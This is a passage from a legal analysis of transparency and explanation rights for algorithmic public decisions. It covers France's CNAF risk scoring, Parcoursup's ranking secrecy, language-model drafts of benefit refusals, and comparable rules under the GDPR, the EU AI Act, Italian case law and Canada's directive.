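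For that top 1 percent, the comparison with SCHUFA is fairly strong, at least on whether someone draws strongly on the score. It is weaker for files lower on the list, which an inspector may not reach. Either way, the numbers are large. In 2021, the funds carried out 254,158 checks because of high scores, and 13.66 million households received benefits, so the software selected nearly one household in fifty.

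On 15 January 2026 CNAF published a new version of the algorithm, which it had begun using that month. It examines two years of data and produces two scores, one for the months in which the fund obtained the household's income through a newer system of monthly reporting and one for the months in which it did not. A weighted combination gives the final score. The published programs contain the coefficient for each characteristic, and an annex lists the corresponding odds ratios, meaning the factor by which a characteristic multiplies the odds. The odds ratio is the exponential of the coefficient. With an invented coefficient of 0.4, it would be

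$$e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$$

A household with an estimated risk of 10 percent has odds of 1 to 9. If it also had this characteristic, its odds would be 1.49 to 9 and its estimated risk would be about 14 percent.

CNAF has thus shown that it can state the rules of its scoring algorithm in detail. Under the tribunals' reading of "basis", however, a household that must repay money after a check is not entitled to a notice about the algorithm or an explanation of how it treated their file. CNAF's publication also leaves out the earlier version, the 2018 model, which was in use when the director refused to end the scoring. La Quadrature du Net requested that version under the Code on 28 January 2026 and was still waiting for it when it and the other claimants filed their brief.

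In *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026), a January press release from La Quadrature du Net, the claimants said they expected a public hearing in the spring and urged the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU Court so that the answer would apply throughout Europe. It is unconfirmed whether a ruling or referral has followed. A judgment in their favour on article 22 could end the scoring system or force the state to give it a firmer legal basis, but it would not necessarily change the meaning of "basis" in the Code.

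### Why a draft may be a basis when a score is not

Even if the courts keep the line between selecting a person and deciding about them, a draft decision seems to belong on the other side of it from a risk score. The argument runs as follows:

1. A decision can be based on an algorithm in part.
2. A risk score is not a basis because it only determines whom an official examines. It contributes nothing to what the official then finds or concludes.
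3. A machine-written draft does contribute findings, a conclusion or both.
4. An official who signs the draft takes responsibility for this content but is not its source.
5. A decision issued from such a draft is therefore based, at least in part, on an algorithm.

The eight "sole basis" judgments count against the claim that a partial basis is enough. It is still the safest step, given the wording of the decree, the formula the Conseil d'État has used, and the fact that Parliament treated full automation separately in 2018.

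The explanation of why a score is not a basis for a decision is much less secure, because the tribunals never put it that way. They said that a sworn agent had carried out a check. This could mean that the agent, not the algorithm, supplied the content of the decision. It could also mean that the article stops applying once any official has examined the case, so that reading and signing a draft would be enough to exclude it. The facts favour the first reading. The inspectors interviewed people, visited homes and wrote reports, and none of their findings came from the score. The Cergy-Pontoise judgment also supports this reading, because the tribunal applied the article even though an inspector had investigated. But no higher court has confirmed it, and an agency that wanted to avoid the duty would challenge it.

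If "basis" meant a legal ground, no algorithm could be one and the article would apply to nothing. A lawyer could use that meaning to dispute the claim that a draft contributes content, arguing that in ordinary legal French the basis of a decision is its ground (a statute, a regulation, the facts of the case) and that a draft only puts these into words. But the same argument would exclude a tax calculator, since the legal ground of Mr K.'s bill is the tax act and the software merely applies it.

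A better version of the objection is that the model takes everything in the draft from the file and the circulars in its prompt. This is true of some sentences. If the draft states that Ms B. earns 1,350 euros and that the limit is 1,400, the model has copied two figures and compared them. But nothing in her file establishes that resigning after a transfer to night shifts makes her arrears her own fault. If the circulars don't settle the point either, that assessment first appears in the draft. The argument is strongest for the evaluative parts of a decision, which are also the parts claimants are most likely to dispute.

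Many lawyers would find the claim about signing the hardest to accept. Junior staff have always written drafts for their superiors to sign, and the law treats the result as the signatory's decision. Nobody thinks Ms B. has a right to know how a trainee reasoned. One answer is that the Code creates a duty for algorithms that has no counterpart for trainees. The rule that a signature makes the decision the official's own determines who had the power to decide and who answers for the result, not where the content came from. Otherwise, an agency could avoid disclosing the algorithm that calculates its tax bills by having an official sign each one.

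The claim that a decision was based on the draft is weaker when an official studies the file, forms a view and then finds that the draft agrees with it, because the official may be a second source of the same content. The draft may still be a basis for the decision, since a decision can have more than one. How much review it takes to make the decision the official's in substance is a separate question from whether the draft counts as a basis.

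### The four arrangements

Applied to Ms B.'s refusal, the two readings of the article lead to different results only where an official takes part.

| Arrangement | If an algorithm must be the sole basis | If supplying part of the content is enough |
|---|---|---|
| A. Software decides, model words the letter | Covered | Covered, mainly because of the software |
| B. Model summarises, official decides | Not covered | Covered if the official's findings rest on the summary |
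| C. Model proposes, official signs | Not covered | Covered, unless the official departs from the proposal |
| D. Agent decides alone | Covered | Covered |

In arrangement A, the rule-based software determines the outcome, so the notice is due whether or not the language model also counts as a basis for the decision. The model counts as a separate basis only if it adds something substantive to the letter, such as a ground the software never applied. Otherwise, an agency could probably explain in one line that the model worded a result reached by other software.

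Arrangement B is the hardest to classify. Like a risk score, a summary directs an official's attention, but it does so inside the file. If the official reads the whole file and uses the summary to find the right pages, the findings are the official's own. If the official reads only the summary, and the summary leaves out the employer's letter, then the finding that Ms B. resigned for no good reason comes from the model. The best objection to treating a summary as a basis for a decision is that a search engine that ranks one circular above another would perhaps count too, and every letter from every agency would soon carry a notice that nobody reads. Counting only tools that supplied a finding or an assessment on which the decision relies would exclude most search engines and spelling checkers. But this test would not give agencies a bright-line rule, and a court that wanted one might well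 exclude summaries altogether.

The argument applies most clearly to arrangement C, where the draft contains the selection of facts, the view that Ms B. is at fault and the refusal. It doesn't matter that a careful official might have refused her anyway, because the tribunals looked at where the findings came from. They did not ask whether the repayment demands would have existed without the algorithm, though often they would not have. If the official disagrees with the draft, discards it and awards the grant, the decision is based on the official's own assessment. Two applicants whose files go through the same model may therefore have different rights, depending on what the official did with each draft.

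Under SCHUFA, a court might find that the proposal to refuse Ms B. in arrangement C is already an automated decision under article 22, if the agency's officials draw strongly on such proposals. The proposal addresses the question the official has to answer, and in that respect it is closer to a final decision than CNAF's risk score is. The agency would presumably answer, as CNAF has, that an internal proposal is not an administrative act.

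Even the narrowest reading covers arrangement D, because the agent finds the facts, assesses them and issues the refusal. The documents it chose to open are part of the same processing, and no later human inquiry separates them from the outcome.

Under arrangements B and C, Ms B. faces the problem of proof that has defeated other claimants. Her letter has an official's signature, and nothing in it shows whether a model wrote the first version. She would lose under the five judgments that demanded evidence from the claimant. But under the Conseil d'État's general rule, the court should seek the evidence from the agency, which alone can produce the draft, the summary and the official's changes, if it has kept them.

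## Parcoursup and the secrecy of deliberations

Even if an agency has kept Ms B.'s draft and the official's changes, it may refuse to hand them over, arguing that they are part of its secret deliberations. In 2018, Parliament accepted this argument for the tools universities use to rank applicants on Parcoursup, the national platform for admission to the first year of higher education. The highest courts have largely upheld that choice. Parcoursup had a record 1,046,000 candidates in 2026, according to LaLIST's *Rapport : Parcoursup 2026* (2026).

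### From APB to Parcoursup

The ministry of higher education introduced an earlier platform, Admission post-bac (APB), in 2011. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) explains that selective courses ranked their own applicants and APB only recorded the result. Non-selective courses are in principle open to anyone with the baccalauréat. When one of them had too many applicants, a national algorithm ranked them by education district, then by how high they had placed the course among their choices, then by family situation. It broke ties with a random number, so some applicants won or lost a place by lottery.

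In August 2017 the CNIL gave the ministry formal notice to end several breaches of the 1978 Data Protection Act. One was that APB assigned students without human involvement. Another was that applicants who contested the result received a standard letter about excess demand and the statutory criteria. The letter gave no information about the algorithm, although article 39 of the Act entitled applicants to know its logic.

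Parliament replaced APB with Parcoursup in an Act of 8 March 2018. Each institution now ranks the applicants to its own courses, and people have to assess the files. This dealt with the complaint about automation, but it replaced one national ranking algorithm with many local ones.

### The national procedure

Parcoursup still has a national algorithm, which matches offers to candidates once the courses have ranked them. Claire Mathieu, a computer scientist who helped design it, describes it as a variant of the Gale-Shapley algorithm in a conference report by Réveillère (2023), *Journée sur les algorithmes d'aide à la décision publique*. Each course offers its places to the candidates at the top of its ranked list. Candidates with several offers keep one and give up the rest, and the courses offer the freed places to the next candidates on their lists. A refusal is final, but a candidate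 who accepts an offer can still give it up if a better one arrives. Candidates on Parcoursup don't rank their choices in advance, as they do in the textbook version, so the algorithm has to wait for their replies and can't run all the rounds at once.

Before the first offers go out, the platform alters each course's ranking to satisfy two quotas, which the head of the education district sets. If at least 5 percent of offers must go to scholarship holders, the platform moves them up until there is at least one among the first 20 candidates, two among the first 40, and so on. To satisfy a cap on candidates from outside the district, it moves some of them down. Mathieu recalls that the people running courses disliked the cap more, since it could lower a candidate they had ranked near the top by dozens or even hundreds of places. The two rules can also conflict, for example if all the scholarship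 holders live outside the district. The designers referred this question to the legislature, which gave priority to the scholarship quota.

The ministry published the algorithm and its code in May 2018, so anyone can read these rules and object to them. Researchers at the Institut des politiques publiques objected to the quotas in October 2026. According to RTL's *Parcoursup* (2026), they found that some courses miss their scholarship quota while some candidates receive "excessive priority", and they proposed adjusting the priorities as candidates reply.

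None of this explains why a course placed one applicant above another. Jacques Grosperrin, the senator who reported on the 2018 bill, therefore expected the national code to be of very limited interest and asked whether the local algorithms should be published instead.

### The local algorithms

When a non-selective course is oversubscribed, a committee examines the applications and proposes a response to the head of the institution. The course can accept applicants or put them on a waiting list, but only selective courses can refuse them. Actu Alt Plus' *Comment Parcoursup sélectionne les dossiers (2027)* (2026), an article on a general news site, gives a 2025 average of 947 applications per course. Reading each one for ten minutes would take almost 160 hours.

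Many committees therefore start with a spreadsheet. The ministry supplies one, and half of the courses used it in 2019, according to Parcoursup's ethics committee, which reports to Parliament. The ministry's spreadsheet has three types of column: school and exam grades, to which the course assigns coefficients; the assessment that the applicant's teachers enter on a form called the *fiche Avenir*; and a compulsory mark that the course's committee gives after examining the file. If the course's committee changes a mark by hand, the spreadsheet keeps a short comment.

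The ethics committee dislikes the term "local algorithm". It maintains that admissions committees have always used spreadsheets, that the preliminary ranking only sets the order in which they examine the files, and that the law requires them to examine each file individually. But a weighted sum in a spreadsheet is an algorithm in the Défenseur des droits' sense, whatever the admissions committee does next. The order also matters, because an applicant ranked 900th can move up only if the committee still has enough time and energy to reconsider their place.

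The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, found in February 2020 that committees were increasingly automating their work. In June 2021, the deputy Valentin added in a written question, *Opacité et caractère arbitraire des algorithmes de la plateforme Parcoursup*, that some committees had admitted to drawing lots between very similar applications, although Parcoursup was supposed to end APB's lottery. The question was still unanswered when it lapsed a year later, at the end of the parliamentary term.

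### The exemption and UNEF's requests

Under the Code's general duties, a course that used a local algorithm would have to give applicants a notice and, on request, the algorithm's rules. The 2018 Act added a paragraph to article L. 612-3 of the Education Code that treats these duties, and the duty of online publication, as fulfilled if the institution informs applicants that they can request the criteria and methods used to examine their application and the pedagogical reasons for the decision. Applicants have one month after a refusal to make this request. The stated purpose is to protect the secrecy of the teaching teams' deliberations.

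The government based this paragraph on a February 2016 Conseil d'État ruling about juries. The court had held that the right of access to administrative documents does not cover the records of a jury's deliberations or the documents the jury prepares for them beforehand, because secrecy follows from the jury's independence. Two legal commentators, Alexandre Lallet and Pearl Nguyen Duy, criticised the ruling. They could not see how disclosing a jury's criteria after the results would harm its independence, and they thought secrecy was unfair to candidates with fewer connections.

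Parliament was not entirely sure what it was voting for. The minister, Frédérique Vidal, told the Senate that the law already provided for the algorithms to be published, but did not make clear whether she meant the local ones. Grosperrin had tabled an amendment to require disclosure of the local algorithms' characteristics, but withdrew it when Vidal said the government's text already met the request. A few weeks later the Senate deleted the paragraph, and the National Assembly restored it.

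The student union UNEF then asked universities for their local algorithms and source code. According to its press statement *Parcoursup* (2020), it approached every institution and none complied. In an opinion of January 2019, the CADA regretted the exemption but accepted that it denied access to third parties such as the union. The administrative tribunal of Guadeloupe disagreed and ordered the Université des Antilles to hand over its algorithm and code. The exemption sets aside the articles on algorithms but does not mention L. 311-1, the general right to obtain administrative documents. The tribunal concluded that only applicants had lost that right, so the union still had it.

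The tribunal followed the wording closely, but the result was odd, since a union could obtain the code and a rejected applicant could not. The Conseil d'État overturned the order on 12 June 2019. In light of the parliamentary debates, it held that the special rule replaced the general right as well. Only applicants could ask, and only about the criteria and methods applied to their own files. Universities could still choose to publish more.

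UNEF had made the same request to the universities of La Réunion and Corsica, and both refused. When these cases reached the Conseil d'État, the union challenged the exemption itself through a *question prioritaire de constitutionnalité* (QPC), a procedure that lets a litigant contest a statute already in force.

### Decision 2020-834 QPC

The Conseil constitutionnel recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents in *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020*. It derived the right from article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of Rights, which entitles society to hold every public official to account. In 2017, it had derived a right of access to public archives from the same article. Parliament may restrict access to administrative documents in the general interest, if the restriction is not disproportionate to its aim.

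The judges accepted the aim of the exemption. Parliament had considered that when an algorithm applies the criteria and methods, choosing them could not be separated from evaluating each application. By keeping them secret, it had protected the independence of the teaching teams and the authority of their decisions.

In assessing proportionality, the judges relied first on human involvement. A course may not decide by algorithm alone, because the committee and the head of the institution must assess the merits of the application. Applicants can also see the expected knowledge and the general criteria before they apply. After a refusal, they can obtain the pedagogical reasons and the weighting of the general criteria, and the reply can include information about the criteria the algorithm used.

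These arrangements mainly benefited applicants, and the judges found that withholding all the criteria from third parties even after the admissions round would be disproportionate. They therefore upheld the exemption subject to a reservation, a binding condition on how it is interpreted. Once the national procedure is over, each institution must publish the criteria it used to examine applications and specify, where relevant, how far it used algorithms to do so. It may publish this information in a report, and must respect applicants' privacy.

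The reservation does not require universities to publish their local algorithms, although UNEF announced on the same day that the judges had ordered them to. The Conseil d'État confirmed this limit on 15 July 2020, when it held that the law did not oblige the universities to disclose the algorithms or the code. The universities had by then sent the union their reports, so the court found nothing left to decide about those. UNEF had won a constitutional right of access to administrative documents but did not obtain the algorithms or code it had asked for. In a legal newsletter that month, the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale called the constitutional decision a balanced compromise and complained that commentators had misread it.

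### Whether setting up a ranking tool is deliberation

UNEF's case depended on separating the tool from the deliberation. A committee chooses one set of coefficients for all applicants but deliberates about particular people, so publishing the coefficients would not reveal what it thought of anyone. The Défenseur des droits had made this point in January 2019, recommending publication of the criteria and how committees applied them, but not their assessment of each application.

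The judges' view that a committee's weights cannot be separated from its evaluation of individual files is true of some committees. If the members see that the ranking puts weak applicants on top and adjust the weights until it looks right, the final weights do reflect a judgement about real applicants. But a committee that fixes its weights in January and doesn't change them has only decided on a policy. Since 2023, courses have also published the weight of each field of assessment before anyone applies, which is hard to reconcile with the judges' view.

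The Cour des comptes also doubted that the committees were really juries, since the head of the institution makes the final decision. More damagingly, it found that the published expectations did not always match the settings committees finally used. It recommended repealing the exemption and argued for publishing the algorithms behind the first sorting. A few weeks later, the Conseil constitutionnel nevertheless cited the published expectations as one reason for finding the secrecy proportionate.

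The ministry defended Parcoursup in September 2023, in reply to a written question by the deputy Latombe, *Problèmes de transparence de Parcoursup*. It argued that Parcoursup had put people back at the centre of the process, that the software only assisted them, that committees examined every file, and that protecting the committees' work did not reflect a wish for opacity. These claims may be true, but an applicant who receives only the criteria cannot check them.

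### A rejected candidate

Suppose that Ms T. applies to a selective course that gives science grades a weight of 40 percent, French grades 20 percent, her teachers' assessment 15 percent and the committee's own mark 25 percent. She has 15, 12, 14 and 13 out of 20, so her score is

$$0.40 \times 15 + 0.20 \times 12 + 0.15 \times 14 + 0.25 \times 13 = 13.75$$

The spreadsheet then deducts half a point from every applicant from her lycée, because the committee thinks the teachers there mark generously. This leaves Ms T. with 13.25, while the last successful applicant has 13.60. Without the deduction, she would have been admitted. Such a setting is plausible. According to UNEF, both the Défenseur des droits and the Cour des comptes had criticised local algorithms for using the lycée of origin as a parameter.

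| What decided the case | Full disclosure, if the Code's duty applied | Report under the reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Four weights | All four | Perhaps "academic results, 60 percent", and the other two |
| Ms T.'s marks | Yes, with their sources | No |
| Deduction for her lycée | Yes | Only if the committee regards the lycée as a criterion |
| Calculation | Yes | A statement that a spreadsheet produced a preliminary ranking |
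| Lowest successful score | Not expressly | No |

With full disclosure, Ms T. would learn that she had lost half a point because of her school. She might not know that this decided the outcome, but she could challenge the deduction in court and say exactly what she objected to.

She may learn very little from the report even if it is accurate. If the course had given French 40 percent and science 20, the words "academic results, 60 percent" would still be correct, but she would have had 13.15 before the deduction instead of 13.75. That 0.6-point difference is larger than the gap between her and the last successful applicant. On a strict reading of the reservation, the report should also mention the deduction, since it affected how the committee examined her application. But a committee could sincerely regard the deduction as a way of making grades comparable and leave it out, and readers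 of the report would not be able to tell.

Ms T. can learn somewhat more through an individual request. The CADA believes that applicants should be able to know the criteria, methods and reasons completely and effectively, which would surely include the deduction. The Conseil constitutionnel held only that the reply can contain information about the algorithm's criteria. She is also entitled to pedagogical reasons, which the Code's rules disclosure does not cover. The course might write that her French is weaker than the successful applicants'. This could be true and sound convincing even though she would have had a place without the deduction.

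### What courses publish now

Before people apply, each course's page on Parcoursup lists the expected knowledge, the general criteria and their importance, and the previous year's admission rate. Afterwards, the course publishes a report containing a written account and a summary table. A decree of February 2021 made these reports compulsory, and the ministry counted more than 11,000 a year in its answer to Latombe.

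In 2025, according to Actu Alt Plus, candidates stopped having to write a motivation letter for every course. For the 2026 session, the ministry instructed committees to be transparent about their ranking methods, according to *Parcoursup* (Alayrangues, 2026), a statement from the French computing society. But Parcoursup's ethics committee, which the statement quotes, found that the "minimal transparency" it had been recommending for eight years, about the criteria for ranking and above all for refusal, was still slow in coming. Alayrangues argues that courses cannot legally withhold either their criteria or their ranking algorithms. The claim about criteria follows from the 2020 decision, but the Conseil d'État rejected the claim about algorithms in July 2020.

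On 20 October 2026 the minister for higher education, Philippe Baptiste, offered "profound" changes on transparency but dismissed calls to abolish Parcoursup as pure demagogy, according to Boursorama's *"Transparence" de Parcoursup* (2026). Six days later the government announced that it would replace the platform in 2028. Before then, the 2027 round is to have public and comprehensible criteria for every course and an explanation of each refusal, according to the Ministère de l'Éducation nationale's *Remplacement de la plateforme Parcoursup, plafonnement du nombre d’élèves par classe*. The government has promised a bill if the reform requires a change in the law. Journal du Net's *Les organisations lycéennes, étudiantes et syndicales quittent la réunion sur Parcoursup* (2026) reports that pupils' and students' organisations and trade unions walked out of a meeting on Parcoursup in November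 over the presence of far-right and employers' representatives.

It is unclear whether "criteria" in this promise includes the coefficients and corrections in a committee's spreadsheet. If it doesn't, Ms T. could receive an explanation in 2027 that doesn't mention the half point.

It is also unconfirmed whether any committee uses generative AI to read applications. Latombe warned the minister in 2023 that this would be a mistake, and the minister did not mention the subject in reply. A committee that used a language model would have to state in its report how far it had used one, because a language model is an algorithm. But the reservation does not expressly require the committee to name the type of tool.

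### Prompts and exchanges with a drafting model

Suppose Ms T.'s committee replaced its spreadsheet with a drafting model and instructed it in the prompt to treat grades from certain schools with caution. If she asked to see the prompt, the committee could probably refuse. The Conseil d'État has interpreted the exemption to cover all documents about the algorithms that courses use to examine applications, and its 2016 ruling protects material that a jury prepares for its deliberations. This instruction is, if anything, harder to separate from the committee's judgement than a coefficient of 0.4. The committee would still have to disclose its criteria, which arguably include caution towards certain schools.

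Ms B.'s agency has no such paragraph to rely on, so it would need one of the secrets listed in point 2 of article L. 311-5 of the Code. The nearest is the secrecy of the deliberations of the government and the responsible authorities within the executive. But L. 311-3-1, which Parliament wrote for individual decisions, would have little effect if an agency could claim to be such an authority whenever one of its officials ruled on a grant. Parliament also saw a need for a special rule to protect university committees, which suggests that ordinary offices lack that protection. The agency could reply that the rule only confirmed the 2016 ruling on juries, but a single official handling a housing file does not much resemble a jury.

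The case for secrecy is stronger for the official's exchanges with the model than for a standing prompt that the agency uses on thousands of files. While working on Ms B.'s refusal, the official might tell the model that they are inclined to refuse, then ask for the best argument in her favour and whether a court would accept night shifts as a good reason to resign. These are unfinished thoughts, like notes in the margin of a file. An official who expected Ms B. to read them might stop asking for the argument in her favour, which would make the decision worse.

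One argument for disclosing the model's half of the exchange is that secrecy protects people from pressure, and a model has no independence to protect. A stronger argument, which also covers the official's half, is that the official's messages shape the text. If the official's first message was "write a refusal", sent before opening the file, Ms B. would learn more about the decision from that message than from anything in the letter. The agency could disclose the standing prompt and the passages that ended up in the decision, and withhold the official's tentative questions. That would be a reasonable compromise, but it would sometimes mislead, because the model's answers depend on the questions it received.

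The 2020 decision limits secrecy even where it applies. The judges accepted it for university admissions because people assess the files and applicants know the general criteria in advance and can obtain reasons afterwards. Even then, the judges required universities to publish the criteria. An agency that offered less would find it hard to justify the same degree of secrecy.

The Conseil constitutionnel had already gone further in 2018 for fully automated decisions. It ruled that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm if disclosing how the algorithm works would infringe one of the secrets in point 2 of L. 311-5. Under arrangement D, where the agent decides alone, an agency that successfully invoked one of these secrets to withhold the agent's operating principles would therefore have shown that the refusal was unlawful. Under arrangement C, where an official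 signs the model's proposal, the agency could avoid this result only if the official had really assessed the case, and the exchange it wanted to withhold might be the best evidence of that.

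## Explanation rights in other legal systems

Even if French law allowed the agency to keep its prompt secret, Ms B. might obtain an explanation under EU law, which applies alongside the Code. Other countries have their own rules for the algorithms that public authorities use. They differ in what triggers the right to an explanation, what the authority must do and what happens after a breach, and they differ most over decisions that a machine drafts and an official signs.

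### The GDPR and a phone contract

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to see the personal data that an organisation holds about them. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making covered by article 22. The regulation requires this "at least in those cases", so an organisation may explain other decisions too. But the right is only certain to apply if the decision was solely automated or, since the SCHUFA judgment, if somebody drew strongly on an automated score to make it.

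In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) defined this information in a dispute over a mobile phone contract at ten euros a month. An operator turned down a customer, CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as a poor risk. The agency told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the rating the operator had relied on. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough.

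CK sued again, and the new court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to hand over scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check its answer.

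The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. But an organisation cannot refuse to explain a system because it is complex. For a credit profile, the judges suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

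Suppose a score starts at 40, adds 3 points for every year at the same address, and has a pass mark of 52. Someone who moved two years ago has 46 points and fails. Telling them that they would have passed after four years is short, true and useful, but it is less than the French decree requires, which would entitle them to the starting value, the 3 points per year and the calculation.

For anyone who uses a language model, the most important words in the judgment are probably "actually applied". They mean that an explanation must be faithful to how the result was produced. A merely plausible explanation is not enough, however clear it is. The judges applied this to CK's two contradictory results by requiring Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had obtained the real one.

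Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled this out because EU law requires a balancing exercise in each case, and a member state can't decide the outcome in advance. An organisation that invokes a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. If the supplier of the agency's drafting model objected to disclosure, the agency could not refuse Ms B on that ground alone. It would have to show the material to the CNIL or a judge. This also lets someone other than the agency check whether the explanation is true, which CK could not have done alone.

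A person who receives no explanation can complain to the data protection authority, sue, and claim compensation for any damage. Article 15 does not void the underlying decision. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether its data protection authority may fine public bodies.

These rules may change. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a wider package on digital law. The law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the GDPR amendments after the package's AI provisions had become law.

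### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many decisions that article 15(1)(h) does not. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, applies when a deployer (the organisation using the system) takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. A human may take the decision, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on such output, but that word is not in the article.

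The high-risk systems in question are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on the list. According to *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft treats a system as high-risk if it analyses eligibility for unemployment benefit and recommends outcomes to case handlers. The guidelines will not bind the courts, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, but national authorities are expected to follow them.

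Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be on the list, such as those that only perform a preparatory task. McCann FitzGerald gives the example of software that summarises medical reports for a case handler. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also exempts software that checks a suspicion an exam supervisor has already formed. By analogy, a tool that summarised Ms B.'s file might be exempt, and so might one that improved a decision an official had already made. The exemption depends on what the system is intended to do, so a tool would not necessarily lose it if its summary happened to leave out her employer's letter.

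A system that profiles people can never be exempt. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's behaviour, reliability or economic situation. A model that assesses whether Ms B. was to blame for her arrears seems to profile her.

Under Article 86, the deployer must give clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The duty to explain the system's role resembles the French duty to state the degree and manner of the algorithm's contribution. Article 86 doesn't mention parameters, weighting, operations or trade secrets. EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

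BEUC argues that "meaningful" should mean what it does in the CJEU's judgment, so an explanation would have to contain enough for the person to recognise a breach and complain about it. This reading is sensible because the two laws use the word for a similar purpose. But the judges tied their definition to the right to contest a solely automated decision, and article 86 contains no equivalent right.

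#### When the right applies

The start date for Article 86 is hard to establish. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, a few days after an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, proposed by the Commission in November 2025, took effect. As published on EUR-Lex, the regulation postpones sections 1 to 3 of chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list. The postponement does not mention chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date did not change.

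Under the literal wording, people have had the right since August 2026. An agency could reply that the postponed sections include article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, so the right covers no systems until December 2027. A claimant could answer that Annex III itself is in force and that lawmakers granted the delay because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Since an agency does not need a technical standard to tell an applicant what a model did, the claimant's reading fits the purpose of the delay better, but the agency's is not absurd.

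A second transitional rule, in article 111(2), could delay the right much further. The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the chapter III date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Even without such a change, public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030. If Ms B.'s agency introduced its model in spring 2027 and refused her the grant in 2028, it could tell her that article 86 would not bind it until August 2030. If it introduced the same model in January 2028, after the chapter III date, she could use the right at once.

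According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, this grace period depends on the system's design staying unchanged. Agencies that rent a language model may receive a new version every few months, and replacing the model could well count as a significant change to the design, though the text is unclear on this.

Member states set the penalties for breaches, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national market surveillance authority. Article 86 does not void a decision that the deployer has failed to explain.

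### Italy: an algorithm the court can understand

After a school reform in 2015, Italy's education ministry used software to assign newly hired teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers sent far from home complained that the software had ignored their preferences. In judgment no. 2270 of 8 April 2019, the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that authorities may automate such work but held that the algorithm must be "knowable". This requirement covers who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it produces a decision, the priorities built into it and the data selected as relevant. The authority must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it.

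The remedy was stronger than anything in the GDPR or the AI Act. The court held that the procedure was invalid simply because it was impossible to understand how the software had assigned the posts. The teachers did not have to prove that a correct algorithm would have placed them elsewhere. French courts, by contrast, have dismissed a missing notice as a formality in many judgments.

In a second judgment, no. 8472 of 13 December 2019, the court added that a human must be able to check, confirm or reject the automated result, and that the algorithm must not discriminate. It briefly dismissed commercial secrecy, reasoning that companies that supply tools for exercising public power accept the transparency that goes with it. The CJEU later took a more cautious approach, which lets a judge withhold some of the material from the person affected.

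Both judgments concerned programs with fixed rules. Parliament legislated on AI in Law no. 132 of 23 September 2025. Article 14 allows public bodies to use AI to support their decisions, but the person who decides remains solely responsible. The body must ensure that the people concerned can find out how the AI works and trace its use. The article itself contains no sanction, so a claimant would probably combine it with the 2019 case law and ask a court to annul the decision. Article 14 also seems to rule out arrangement D, where an agent decides alone.

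### Canada: duties that grow with the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board first issued in 2019, binds federal departments. It defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgment of human decision-makers. Coverage therefore does not depend on whether an algorithm was a basis for the decision, or the only basis.

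Before using a system, a department answers a published questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels:

| Level | Likely impact on people | Can the system decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Yes |
| II | Moderate, short-term and reversible | Yes |
| III | High, lasting and difficult to reverse | No, a human makes the final decision |
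| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | No, a human makes the final decision |

Other duties, such as outside review of the system, increase with the level. Ms B.'s grant could be rated level II if the department considers the amount of money, or level III if it considers the risk of eviction. The department fills in the questionnaire itself but must publish the result.

The directive requires notice before the decision and a meaningful explanation afterwards. When a department refuses a benefit, the explanation covers the role of the system, the data and their sources, the criteria and operations, the system's output, and the main factors that led to the decision. These requirements are close to those in the French decree and much more detailed than those in article 86. The output matters particularly for drafting models because it lets the applicant see what the model proposed before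 the official acted. Departments must also keep the right to access proprietary software for testing, investigations and lawsuits.

The Treasury Board revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to adapt older systems. The directive is difficult for applicants to enforce because it is an instruction from the government to its own departments. The Treasury Board can take measures against departments that ignore it, but an applicant generally cannot sue on it alone. They would have to ask a court to review the refusal as unfair or unreasonable and cite the directive in support.

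### Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom

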